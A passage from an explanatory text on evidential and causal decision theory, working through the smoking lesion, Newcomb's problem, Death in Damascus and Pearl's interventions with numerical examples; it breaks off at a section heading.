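Few people have firm intuitions about predictors, so critics of EDT prefer a medical case. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the usual version to Skyrms (1980), who blamed an arterial lesion. Other writers blame a gene. It makes people inclined to smoke and, by a separate route, gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. (Tobacco companies promoted a story like this in the 1950s.) We can use these numbers:

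- Half the population has the gene.
- People smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the gene and 0.2 if they don't.
- They get cancer with probability 0.9 if they have the gene and 0.1 if they don't.
- Smoking is worth +1 to the agent, and cancer −1000.

By Bayes' rule, a smoker has the gene with probability 0.8 and a non-smoker with probability 0.2. Hence

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

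P(cancer | don't smoke) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Smoking has a value of 1 − 740 = −739 and abstaining a value of −260, so the simple calculation says not to smoke.

Almost everyone thinks this advice is wrong. The agent's chance of cancer is 0.9 if she has the gene and 0.1 if she lacks it, whether or not she smokes. Smoking makes her better off by 1 in both cases. If someone else made her smoke or abstain, her chance of cancer would be 0.5 either way. Abstaining would give her a more optimistic estimate of her health, but it would not reduce her risk of cancer, and she would lose the pleasure of smoking.

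### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that 0.74 and 0.26 are the wrong probabilities for her to use. They suit an observer who knows nothing about her except whether she smokes, but she knows more. The gene presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, and she can tell whether she has one.

Suppose that the craving occurs in 7/8 of people with the gene and 1/8 of people without it, and that people with the craving smoke with probability 0.9 and people without it with probability 0.1, whether or not they have the gene. These figures reproduce our original smoking rates of 0.8 and 0.2. If smoking is still worth +1 to the agent, conditioning on the craving as well as the act gives the last two rows below.

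| What she knows about herself | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance of cancer if she abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.74 | 0.26 | −739 | −260 |
| She has the craving | 0.80 | 0.80 | −799 | −800 |
| She has no craving | 0.20 | 0.20 | −199 | −200 |

The craving is bad news, but she has already had that news, and smoking adds nothing to it. EDT now tells her to smoke.

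Ellery Eells generalised the argument in the early 1980s. He held that a common cause can influence what a rational person does only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a "metatickle", and let C be the common cause. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out the steps. Given T, the act is equally likely with and without C:

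P(a | T & C) = P(a | T & not-C).

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so given T, the act is no evidence about C. It is then no evidence about the states that C produces either:

P(s | a & T) = P(s | T).

T "screens off" the state from the act. The name "tickle defense" comes from an imaginary agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box.

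Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He thought an agent should evaluate her options using the probabilities she expects to have at the end of deliberation, when she knows what she prefers and the act would give her no new evidence.

The defence works only if the screening off is nearly complete. Cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is good, so EDT will still forbid smoking if it raises the agent's probability of cancer by more than 0.001, given everything she knows about herself. With the numbers above, that happens if smoking raises her probability of having the gene by more than 0.00125, so a rough idea of how much she enjoys cigarettes will not be enough.

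It also needs the gene to work through her desires. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in a 2014 book, seems right to answer that such an agent chooses only whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene.

Agents who don't know their own desires are a bigger problem. Ahmed suggests that deliberation will inform them, because as the agent settles on smoking she becomes confident that she will smoke, and so learns about her desire. But *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that smoking is still bad news while she is only fairly confident, and that the value of not smoking is undefined once she is certain. The same post describes a case in which the gene causes a desire so overwhelming that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither.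 The agent lacks the gene and only slightly prefers smoking, but she doesn't know this. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent news, and EDT recommends it. The post expresses some doubt that the story is coherent, though it looks coherent enough to be a real difficulty for EDT.

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought a decision theory should also advise people who fall short of this ideal. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that we should compare the best versions of the theories, and that CDT also makes demands that ordinary people can't meet, such as weighing every relevant causal hypothesis. That is a fair way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help the smoker who is unsure of her own desires. EDT gives her bad advice,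 while CDT tells her to smoke even with the same limited self-knowledge.

### Does the defence carry over to Newcomb's problem?

Eells thought that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor must have forecast the agent's choice from something in her mind. If that factor influences her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, then they screen off the prediction from the act, meaning that her choice gives her no further evidence about what was predicted. The million is then equally likely to be there whichever option she takes, so taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff.

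Skyrms objected that an agent who deliberates in this way may never get that far. Let x be the probability she currently gives to taking both boxes. Skyrms assumed that x rises while two-boxing has the higher value and falls while one-boxing does. He also assumed that the gap between P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes) closes as x approaches 0 or 1, because she then knows what she is going to do. If the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), for example, it is 0.8 at x = 1/2, as it would be with R = 0.9, so one-boxing looks better and x falls. When x reaches about 0.0003, the gap is down to 0.001, the two options tie, and deliberation stops. If x fell any further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again, so the agent remains almost, but not completely, certain that she will take one box. She ends up two-boxing only if x started above about 0.9997.

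Eells answered by adding an urge to reach a decision. Huttegger thinks this goes beyond EDT, because impatience is not part of the agent's preferences over outcomes. In Huttegger's model, which changes a different assumption, the two conditional probabilities approach each other as deliberation continues, whatever x is. A tie does not stop deliberation, because an agent who still sees a correlation still has something to find out. Eventually the gap between the probabilities falls below 0.001 and the agent becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

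Khan shows that this agreement with CDT does not extend to every problem. In Death in Damascus, Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts her movements with 99% accuracy, has already chosen the city in which to wait. Survival adds 10 to her payoff and the journey subtracts 1. Ordinary EDT recommends staying, which avoids the journey, while one deliberative version of CDT arrives at a 0.474 probability of fleeing. In Huttegger's model, staying is better whenever P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and P(Death in Aleppo | flee) add up to more than 0.9. They start at 0.01 and 0.99. If they approach each other at the same speed, their sum remains 1, so Tereza becomes certain that she will stay, and removing the correlation does not by itself lead her to the same choice as that version of CDT.

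Even in Newcomb's problem, Huttegger's result requires that deliberation can uncover whatever the predictor used. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, in which case some correlation between her act and the prediction remains however much she introspects. Neal's condition (k) in effect requires such a correlation, because R must stay unchanged by knowledge that explicitly includes her private inclinations and the progress of her deliberations. If a metatickle screens off the prediction, (k) fails and she no longer faces Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it.

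So EDT need not treat the smoking case and Newcomb's problem alike. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence can yield a version of EDT on which the agent smokes and takes both boxes. But an evidentialist who conditions on everything she knows can also smoke and take one box, if she can detect what the gene does to her but not what the predictor saw. This is roughly Ahmed's position.

### Ahmed's case for EDT

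In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) recommends thinking about what one's decisions reveal instead of what they cause. He thinks most of the supposed real-life counterexamples disappear once we account for the agent's self-knowledge. The exceptions he allows are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are alike. In the textbook's version, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. An agent who is 80% confident that her partner will do as she does expects 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent. EDT recommends silence and CDT recommends confessing, and neither answer is obviously wrong.

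Ahmed also endorses the "why aincha rich?" argument against two-boxing. One-boxers do better on average, and making money was the only aim. Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers had better options. A one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000 instead. Similarly, flying business class does not make anyone rich, even though business-class passengers are richer than other passengers.

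That answer is harder to give in a case that Ahmed calls Betting on the Past, which Weirich (2015) describes in a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Alice is highly confident that her choices are both free and determined by the past. Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second of these two bets.

| | P is true | P is false |
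|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Since nothing Alice does now affects the past, CDT recommends the first bet, which leaves her $9 better off than the second whether P is true or false. But if determinism is true, she takes the second bet only if P is true and the first only if P is false, so her choice is between winning a dollar with the second and losing a dollar with the first. The causalist replies that when Alice takes the first bet and loses, she would have lost more with the second. But Alice believes that losing the second bet is impossible, so appealing to what the other option would have paid has less force here than in Newcomb's problem.

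Ahmed traces the two-boxer's reasoning to the principle that it is irrational to take an option if you know that some identifiable alternative would have left you better off. He then argues that CDT violates this principle when choices come in sequence. In his Newcomb-Insurance problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Before opening the opaque box, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The payments add up to these totals.

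| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, the bet on "right" is favourable. A follower of CDT may therefore take both boxes, bet "right" and collect $25, though taking one box and betting "wrong" would have paid $75 for certain. EDT also recommends a dominated plan. At R = 0.9 it recommends taking one box and betting "right", which is $50 worse in each column than taking both boxes and betting "wrong". But unlike causalists, evidentialists never accepted the dominance principle. Ahmed holds that dominance is a reason to choose only when the states are evidentially independent of the options.

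Weirich thinks a causalist can keep the principle for single choices and drop it for sequences, because an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't settle which form of dominance to accept. EDT still faces an awkward fact, which the textbook stresses. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, so an agent who follows EDT goes against the advice she knows a better-informed friend would give.

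### Probabilities for one's own acts

All these calculations use P(s | a), which is normally defined as P(s & a) / P(a). This ratio is undefined if P(a) = 0, so EDT assigns no value to one-boxing for an agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such an agent when they say that EDT takes one box. Huttegger avoids the problem by setting P(s | a) to the limit it approaches as P(a) shrinks to zero.

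Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn raise a more general difficulty. They deny that someone who is deliberating should assign her options any probabilities at all, including those between 0 and 1. Both start from the idea that probabilities guide betting. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), reconstructs Spohn's argument. Suppose a woman values driving to work 5 units more than walking, and someone offers her a bet that she will walk. If the bet costs 90 and pays 100, she accepts it and walks, because the gain of 10 exceeds the 5 she loses by not driving. If it costs 1 and pays 4, the gain would be only 3, so she declines and drives. She will pay 90% of the prize for the first bet but not 25% for the second. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain, not the odds, so it does not reveal how likely she thinks she is to walk.

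Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent who prefers a to b should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize for a bet on a, because she can accept the bet and then do a. If her betting rate measures her probability, she is certain that she will do a. Then b is no longer a serious possibility for her, and a rule of rational choice has no option left to exclude. Levi accepts that an agent could consistently assign probabilities to her options, but holds that they would be useless in deciding. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives similar restrictions from a ban on circularity in choice, modelled on the bans that Russell and others used against logical paradoxes.

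If P(a) does not exist, it seems that P(s | a) does not exist either, and EDT cannot evaluate the act. Rabinowicz answers that Jeffrey's formula never uses P(a) on its own. An agent can have conditional probabilities without unconditional ones, provided she could add the missing ones consistently. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the description gives R but not the probability that she takes one box. However, Jeffrey's original theory implies probabilities for acts, so this answer requires weakening its axioms. Further conditional probabilities can also determine the missing unconditional ones. If R = 0.9 and she also thinks that a full box makes one-boxing 90% likely and an empty box makes it 10% likely, the only consistent probability for one-boxing is 1/2.

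Others reject the betting arguments. Rabinowicz objects to Levi that someone who doubts whether she will do *a* may reasonably refuse to pay almost the whole prize for a bet on it. Levi replies that "accept the bet and do *a*" is a single option under her control, which leaves no room for the doubt. James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), holds that the argument depends on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that having beliefs about one's own acts is essential to agency. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the main arguments against probabilities for one's own acts and suggests many uses for these probabilities. The betting test runs into a problem with the woman deciding whether to walk, because the bet gives her a new reason to walk and so changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

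Rabinowicz's answer seems to save Jeffrey's formula even if Levi and Spohn are right. It does not save the models of deliberation that Skyrms and Huttegger use, because those models track how the agent's probability of two-boxing changes as she deliberates. An evidentialist who gives up probabilities for her own acts can still appeal to the smoker's craving, which she can notice without predicting what she will do.

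## Holding the world fixed under supposition: causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability given the act, so a mere correlation counts as much as an effect. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses a different weight. The idea goes back to Robert Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in May 1972, just after he discovered Newcomb's problem. He proposed using the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, then s would hold". An act can be evidence for a state without contributing to it, and he thought that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason for the act.

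Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, built a theory on this proposal. They call such a conditional a *counterfactual*, even though the agent may go on to do the act. If a □→ s stands for "if I did a, s would hold", their formula is

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) × u(a, s).

They kept V for Jeffrey's news value and used U for what they considered genuine expected utility, a measure of how well the act would serve the agent's goals.

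Stalnaker's letter describes a smoker who thinks it equally likely that a gene explains the correlation between smoking and cancer and that smoking causes cancer. In the smoking example above, 74% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers got cancer. If the gene is responsible, his chance of cancer is 0.5 whether or not he smokes. If smoking is responsible, it is 0.74 if he smokes and 0.26 if he doesn't. The probability that he would get cancer if he smoked is the average of 0.5 and 0.74, which is 0.62, and the probability that he would get it if he abstained is 0.38. The difference is half what conditioning gives, because only half of his credence is in the causal explanation, but it is still a strong reason not to smoke.

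### Lewis's formula

David Lewis's version, from 1981, puts the causation into the states. A *dependency hypothesis*, K, is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. She does not know which hypothesis is true, so she values the act under each one and takes the average:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(a & K).

As Neal notes, Lewis thought it essential that the weights be P(K) and not P(K | a). We can see why from the fact that Jeffrey's V(a) is the same for any division into states. If the states are dependency hypotheses,

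V(a) = Σ P(K | a) × V(a & K).

If Lewis had made the weights on dependency hypotheses conditional on the act, he would have restated EDT. The agent's act may be evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, but it cannot make one true, because each hypothesis already covers everything her act could influence. Lewis objected that EDT recommends "managing the news" about things outside the agent's control.

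Lewis's version of CDT agrees with Gibbard and Harper's if there is always a fact about which state each act would lead to, and if act and state together determine everything the agent cares about. A dependency hypothesis is then a list of counterfactuals, one for each act, and P(a □→ s) is the total probability of the lists that include a □→ s. Grouping the terms in Lewis's sum by the state that a would lead to gives Gibbard and Harper's sum.

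But sometimes there may be no such fact. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" may both be false. Gibbard and Harper's formula then multiplies both losses by zero, giving the bet an expected loss of zero. Lewis avoided this by having a dependency hypothesis specify what the *chances* would be under each act. With a chance of 1/2 for heads, the bet has an expected loss of $99.50.

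James Joyce doubts that even the chances are always determinate. For example, he thinks there is no answer to the question of how likely your daughter would be to become a dentist if you had one more child than you ever will. Versions of CDT can also disagree when the agent already has evidence about the outcome of her choice, as Stern discusses in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*.

CDT considers whether the result depends on the choice, which Gallow calls causal influence, rather than whether the choice would cause the result. In an example that Gallow takes from Brian Hedden, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock at it. If you throw yours, it will deflect the first rock and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break whatever you do. CDT therefore gives throwing no credit for the broken window and counts the effort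 against it.

### Newcomb's problem by both formulas

Let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Her choice does not affect the contents, so the box would be full if she took one box with probability p, and it would be full if she took both with probability p as well. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

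Lewis's theory uses two dependency hypotheses here. On the first, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. On the second, one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing $1,000. The agent's credences in them are p and 1 − p, so Lewis's formula gives the same two lines.

Two-boxing is therefore $1,000 ahead for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy R affects the expected payoffs only through p. With R = 0.9, p is 0.9 for an agent who is certain she will take one box, 0.5 for one who thinks both acts equally likely, and 0.1 for one who is certain she will take both.

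| Credence that the box is full | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

An agent who follows CDT would much rather be in the first row than the third, but choosing differently now cannot change which row she is in.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under CDT, if the other copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so one act is again better by a fixed amount, here 1, whatever the value of p. They object that CDT holds one copy's act constant while it varies the other's, although the two acts must match.

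Unconditional probabilities lead to two-boxing only if the states are well chosen. Suppose the agent uses "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Then one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, the same figures EDT gives. This calculation wrongly treats the predictor's success as something she can't affect. If the forecast was "one box", she makes it correct by taking one box and incorrect by taking two.

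The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows that Gibbard and Harper's formula handles these states correctly. The probability that the predictor would be right if she took one box is p, and the probability that it would be right if she took both is 1 − p. Substituting these weights restores the $1,000 lead. Lewis dealt with the problem by allowing only dependency hypotheses as states.

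### Imaging

In 1976, Lewis had described another way to suppose something, called *imaging*. Imaging on an event moves the probability of each world where the event fails to the most similar world where it holds. Worlds where it already holds keep their own probability.

Four worlds are enough to model Newcomb's problem. With R = 0.9 and both acts equally likely, the two worlds where the predictor is right have probability 0.45 each, and the other two have 0.05 each.

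| World | Original probability | Conditioning on one-boxing | Imaging on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing discards the two-boxing worlds and doubles the probabilities of the others, so the box is full with probability 0.9. Imaging on one-boxing changes the act but keeps the contents fixed, so the 0.05 from "both boxes, full" moves to "one box, full", and the 0.45 from "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty". The box is then full with probability 0.5, the same as before the supposition. Imaging on two-boxing also gives 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000.

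The larger transfer moves 0.45 of the probability from a world where the predictor is right to one where it is wrong. A predictor with 90% accuracy is therefore right only half the time under the supposition of one-boxing. Two-boxers accept this because supposing a different act doesn't change a forecast that has already been made. One-boxers think it shows that imaging discards the most important fact in the problem, the predictor's accuracy.

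Lewis's rule requires a single most similar world, but there may be several. Peter Gärdenfors generalised it in 1982 by allowing a world's probability to be divided among them. Joyce builds CDT on a rule of this kind. For each world w and act a, let wᵃ be a probability distribution over worlds where the agent does a. The probability of s under the supposition is then

Pᵃ(s) = Σ P(w) × wᵃ(s),

where the sum runs over all worlds. In the coin example, a world where you decline the bet would pass half its probability to a world where you take it and win, and half to a world where you take it and lose. Gallow proves that this approach gives the same values as Lewis's if each wᵃ matches the chances there would be if the agent did a, and if she has no advance evidence of how those chances will turn out. Where no such chances exist, as with the imaginary dentist, Joyce can still use imaging.

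Once an agent has chosen, she should go back to conditioning, now on the choice she made. If she takes both boxes, she has learned something about herself, and her probability that the opaque box is full should fall to 0.1. Stalnaker said that she should then be willing to bet against finding the million, though she should have bet on finding it if she had taken one box. He did not think this gave her reason to regret her choice, since choosing differently would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

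### Why the counterfactuals must not backtrack

Imaging gave 0.5 because we took the most similar world to be the one with the same contents. We could instead choose the one that keeps the predictor right or wrong as before. Then "both boxes, empty", where the predictor is right, passes its 0.45 to "one box, full", and "both boxes, full" passes its 0.05 to "one box, empty". The box is now full with probability 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, the same as if we had conditioned. Because this rule doesn't change the probability that the predictor is right, the answer is R however likely the two acts were beforehand.

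A counterfactual that revises the past to fit the supposed act is said to *backtrack*. Gallow imagines someone who takes both boxes, faces a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. Many people can hear both of these sentences as true:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had taken one box, the forecast would still have been "both", and you would have got nothing.

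The first sentence backtracks. Terence Horgan used the backtracking reading to defend one-boxing in 1981. On that reading, if the agent took one box, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and she would probably be rich, and if she took both, she would probably find the opaque box empty. Gibbard and Harper's own formula then gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing at R = 0.9.

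Ordinary English allows this backtracking reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man, known to insist on eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. He can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their counterfactuals do not backtrack. Horgan's opponents then don't have to defend a claim about ordinary English, though they still have to explain why an agent should care about the quantity they have defined.

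One reason comes from a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone at the edge of a cliff should not reason that if she jumped, she would have a parachute, even if she would never jump without one. This is a good objection to unrestricted backtracking, but it doesn't refute Horgan. The woman on the cliff can see that she has no parachute, while the agent in Newcomb's problem does not know what is in the box. A one-boxer can limit her revisions to the parts of the past she is uncertain about, as EDT does.

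Lewis wanted to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he needed a standard of similarity that would give the non-backtracking reading without mentioning causes. His *Philosophical Papers Volume II* bases similarity on how well worlds match in particular facts and how far one conforms to the laws of the other. On his account, the nearest world where a two-boxer takes one box matches the actual world until shortly before she chooses, when a small violation of the actual laws makes it diverge. The forecast was made before the divergence, so it stays the same. Brian Skyrms was not trying to analyse causation this way, and stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed whatever lies outside the agent's influence. His approach is simpler, but it takes the notion of influence for granted.

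Both approaches are harder to apply if the laws are deterministic. Any world where the agent chooses differently must then have a different past or violate our laws, although the agent apparently influences neither. Ahmed's Betting on the Past case depends on which of these would happen. On the causal reading, Gallow denies both that the initial conditions would have been different and that someone would have violated the actual laws. This follows from his definition of a causal counterfactual, but it makes the situation the agent is supposing hard to describe.

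### Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence that the box is full changes as she leans towards an act, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. In other problems, such as Death in Damascus, which Khan's Tereza faced, the same kind of change reverses the ranking of the acts. In Gibbard and Harper's original version, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo.

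Suppose that Death is again right with probability 0.99, but that survival has a utility of 1 and the journey does not reduce utility. Let f be the man's probability that he will flee. His probability that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f). CDT assigns this value to staying, because the man survives by staying in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo.

| Probability of fleeing | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
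|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.108 |

If he is fairly sure that he will stay, fleeing looks much better, but if that persuades him to flee, staying then looks much better. EDT avoids this instability because it gives both acts a value of 0.01 whatever he expects to do.

In Andy Egan's psychopath button case (2007), only one option is risky. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that pressing is worth 1 if he survives and −9 if he dies, and that not pressing is worth 0. Suppose also that the probability that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't.

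If Paul is currently sure that he won't press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05. CDT then values pressing at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it recommends pressing. If he becomes sure that he will press, his credence rises to 0.95 and the value falls to 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 9 = −8.5. EDT uses −8.5 from the start and recommends not pressing, and Egan agrees with that recommendation.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not refute CDT, Egan's don't either. Paul cannot change whether he is a psychopath, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot change what is in the box. But a two-boxer could reasonably find Paul's case more troubling, because Paul loses his reason to press the button as soon as he decides to press it, whereas someone who has decided to take both boxes still prefers to take both.

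### Repairs and their costs

Richard Jeffrey introduced *ratifiable* decisions in the 1983 edition of his book. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent would have once she had finally decided on it. He hoped this would make evidential theory agree with CDT.

In Newcomb's problem it does. At R = 0.9, an agent who has finally decided on one box assigns a probability of 0.9 to the opaque box being full. If this probability depends on her decision and not on whether she carries it out, she would do $1,000 better by taking both boxes. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, but two-boxing is. Jeffrey later conceded that the two theories still disagree in some cases even with this addition. Joyce objects that the reason for requiring ratifiability is itself causal, so the amended theory is no longer purely evidential.

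Paul Weirich and William Harper brought the test into CDT by asking whether an option maximises causal expected utility given that the agent takes it. The test keeps CDT from telling Paul to press the button, but it also rejects not pressing, because given that he doesn't press, pressing is worth 0.5. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option either, unless he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict. If Death is equally likely to be in each city given that the man tosses, then neither city is a better choice than the toss. Tossing a coin may not help Paul, since perhaps only a psychopath would leave such a decision to chance.

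Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce instead study the equilibrium that deliberation reaches. The agent raises her probability of an act while it looks better than the alternative and lowers it while it looks worse. The man in Damascus ends up with a probability of fleeing of f = 0.5, or somewhat lower if the journey is costly, as in Khan's version. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.9x, where x is his probability of pressing. Pressing and not pressing tie when this credence is 0.1, so he stops at x = 1/18, or about 0.056.

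It is not clear what he should do then. Both options have a value of zero, so CDT permits him to press the button, although he will regret the decision as soon as he is sure he will press it. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the act, and Joyce denies that it does. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation is supposed to settle on an option, not a probability distribution over options.

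Ahmed gave a sharper objection in 2014, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes up. Suppose the unpredictable coin costs a tenth of the value of survival. At f = 0.5, the man values staying and fleeing at 0.5 each and paying for the coin at 0.4, so he refuses to pay. But people who choose a city themselves meet Death 99% of the time, while those who let the coin choose meet him only half the time. This seems to be the most serious objection to the equilibrium approach, because the man's estimate of his chances is far above the 1% survival rate he should expect if he declines the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concludes that CDT's dependency hypotheses are systematically too limited.

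Another repair makes ratifiability a matter of degree. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow looks for a middle course between EDT, which weighs all the news an act provides, and orthodox CDT, which ignores it. In a choice between a and b, the degree to which a is ratifiable is the value of a minus the value of b, both calculated assuming that the agent does a. David Barnett made a similar proposal in 2022.

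The option with the higher degree is the better one. Pressing scores −8.5, and not pressing scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so Paul should not press the button. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000. In Damascus, both options score −0.98, so even a small cost of travel makes staying better.

Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent is going to take and that has better prospects than the others because of what taking it reveals. Gallow argues more generally that any theory that removes instability must reject the *sure-thing principle*, a form of dominance. This is awkward for two-boxers, whose original argument in Newcomb's problem appealed to dominance. Rhys Borchert and Spencer also argue that solutions to the unstable cases are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes.

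## Interventions in a causal graph

Imaging gives the two-boxer's answer only if the nearest one-boxing world has the same contents in the opaque box. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method determines what stays fixed without first comparing worlds. It involves writing down how each fact comes about, then changing only the part that produces the act.

The usual notation is a *causal graph*, a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. The variables with arrows into X are its *parents*. Each variable has a rule that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying the rules together gives the probability of a complete state:

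P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × P(x₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

A *structural equation model* represents the same causal structure with functions. Each variable equals a function of its parents and an *error term*, a random quantity that stands for everything else that affects the variable. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes these equations with := instead of an equals sign because the right-hand side determines the left and not the other way round. The error terms must be independent of one another. Any outside factor that affects two variables must therefore be included as a separate variable with an arrow to each, so leaving out an arrow makes a claim about the world, just as drawing one does.

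### Seeing and doing

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper that first appeared in 1994, assumes that every mechanism stays as it is unless someone specifically alters it. To set X to the value x from outside, which Pearl writes do(X = x), we delete X's own factor from the product and put x wherever X appears as a parent:

P(all the other variables | do(X = x)) = the product of every factor except P(x | parents of X).

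Conditioning on X = x and intervening to set X = x both discard the states in which X has another value. Conditioning then divides the probability of every remaining state by the same number, P(x). The do-operator instead divides each state's probability by P(x | parents of X), which can differ from state to state, so probabilities increase by the largest factor in states where the parents of X made x least likely.

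*Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a rat. The rat eats arsenic with probability 0.4. It dies with probability 0.8 if it eats arsenic and 0.01 if it doesn't. Finding the rat dead raises the probability that it ate arsenic to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.006), or about 0.98. The paper prints 0.84 because of a misplaced decimal point. Shooting the rat leaves the probability of arsenic at 0.4, since the death no longer depends on what the rat ate. Observing and intervening agree when applied to the cause instead of the effect. The rat dies with probability 0.8 whether we see it eat arsenic or feed it arsenic ourselves.

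With structural equations, an intervention on X replaces the equation for X with the constant x. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves in the proof assistant Lean that this removes exactly the same dependencies as deleting the arrows into X. The graph does not record the value x, so do(one box) and do(both boxes) give the same graph with different equations. Makhija also proves that setting X can change another variable only if a chain of arrows leads from X to that variable. In Newcomb's problem, no such chain leads from the act to the contents of the box, which formalizes the claim that nothing the agent does now can change them.

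### The lesion under intervention

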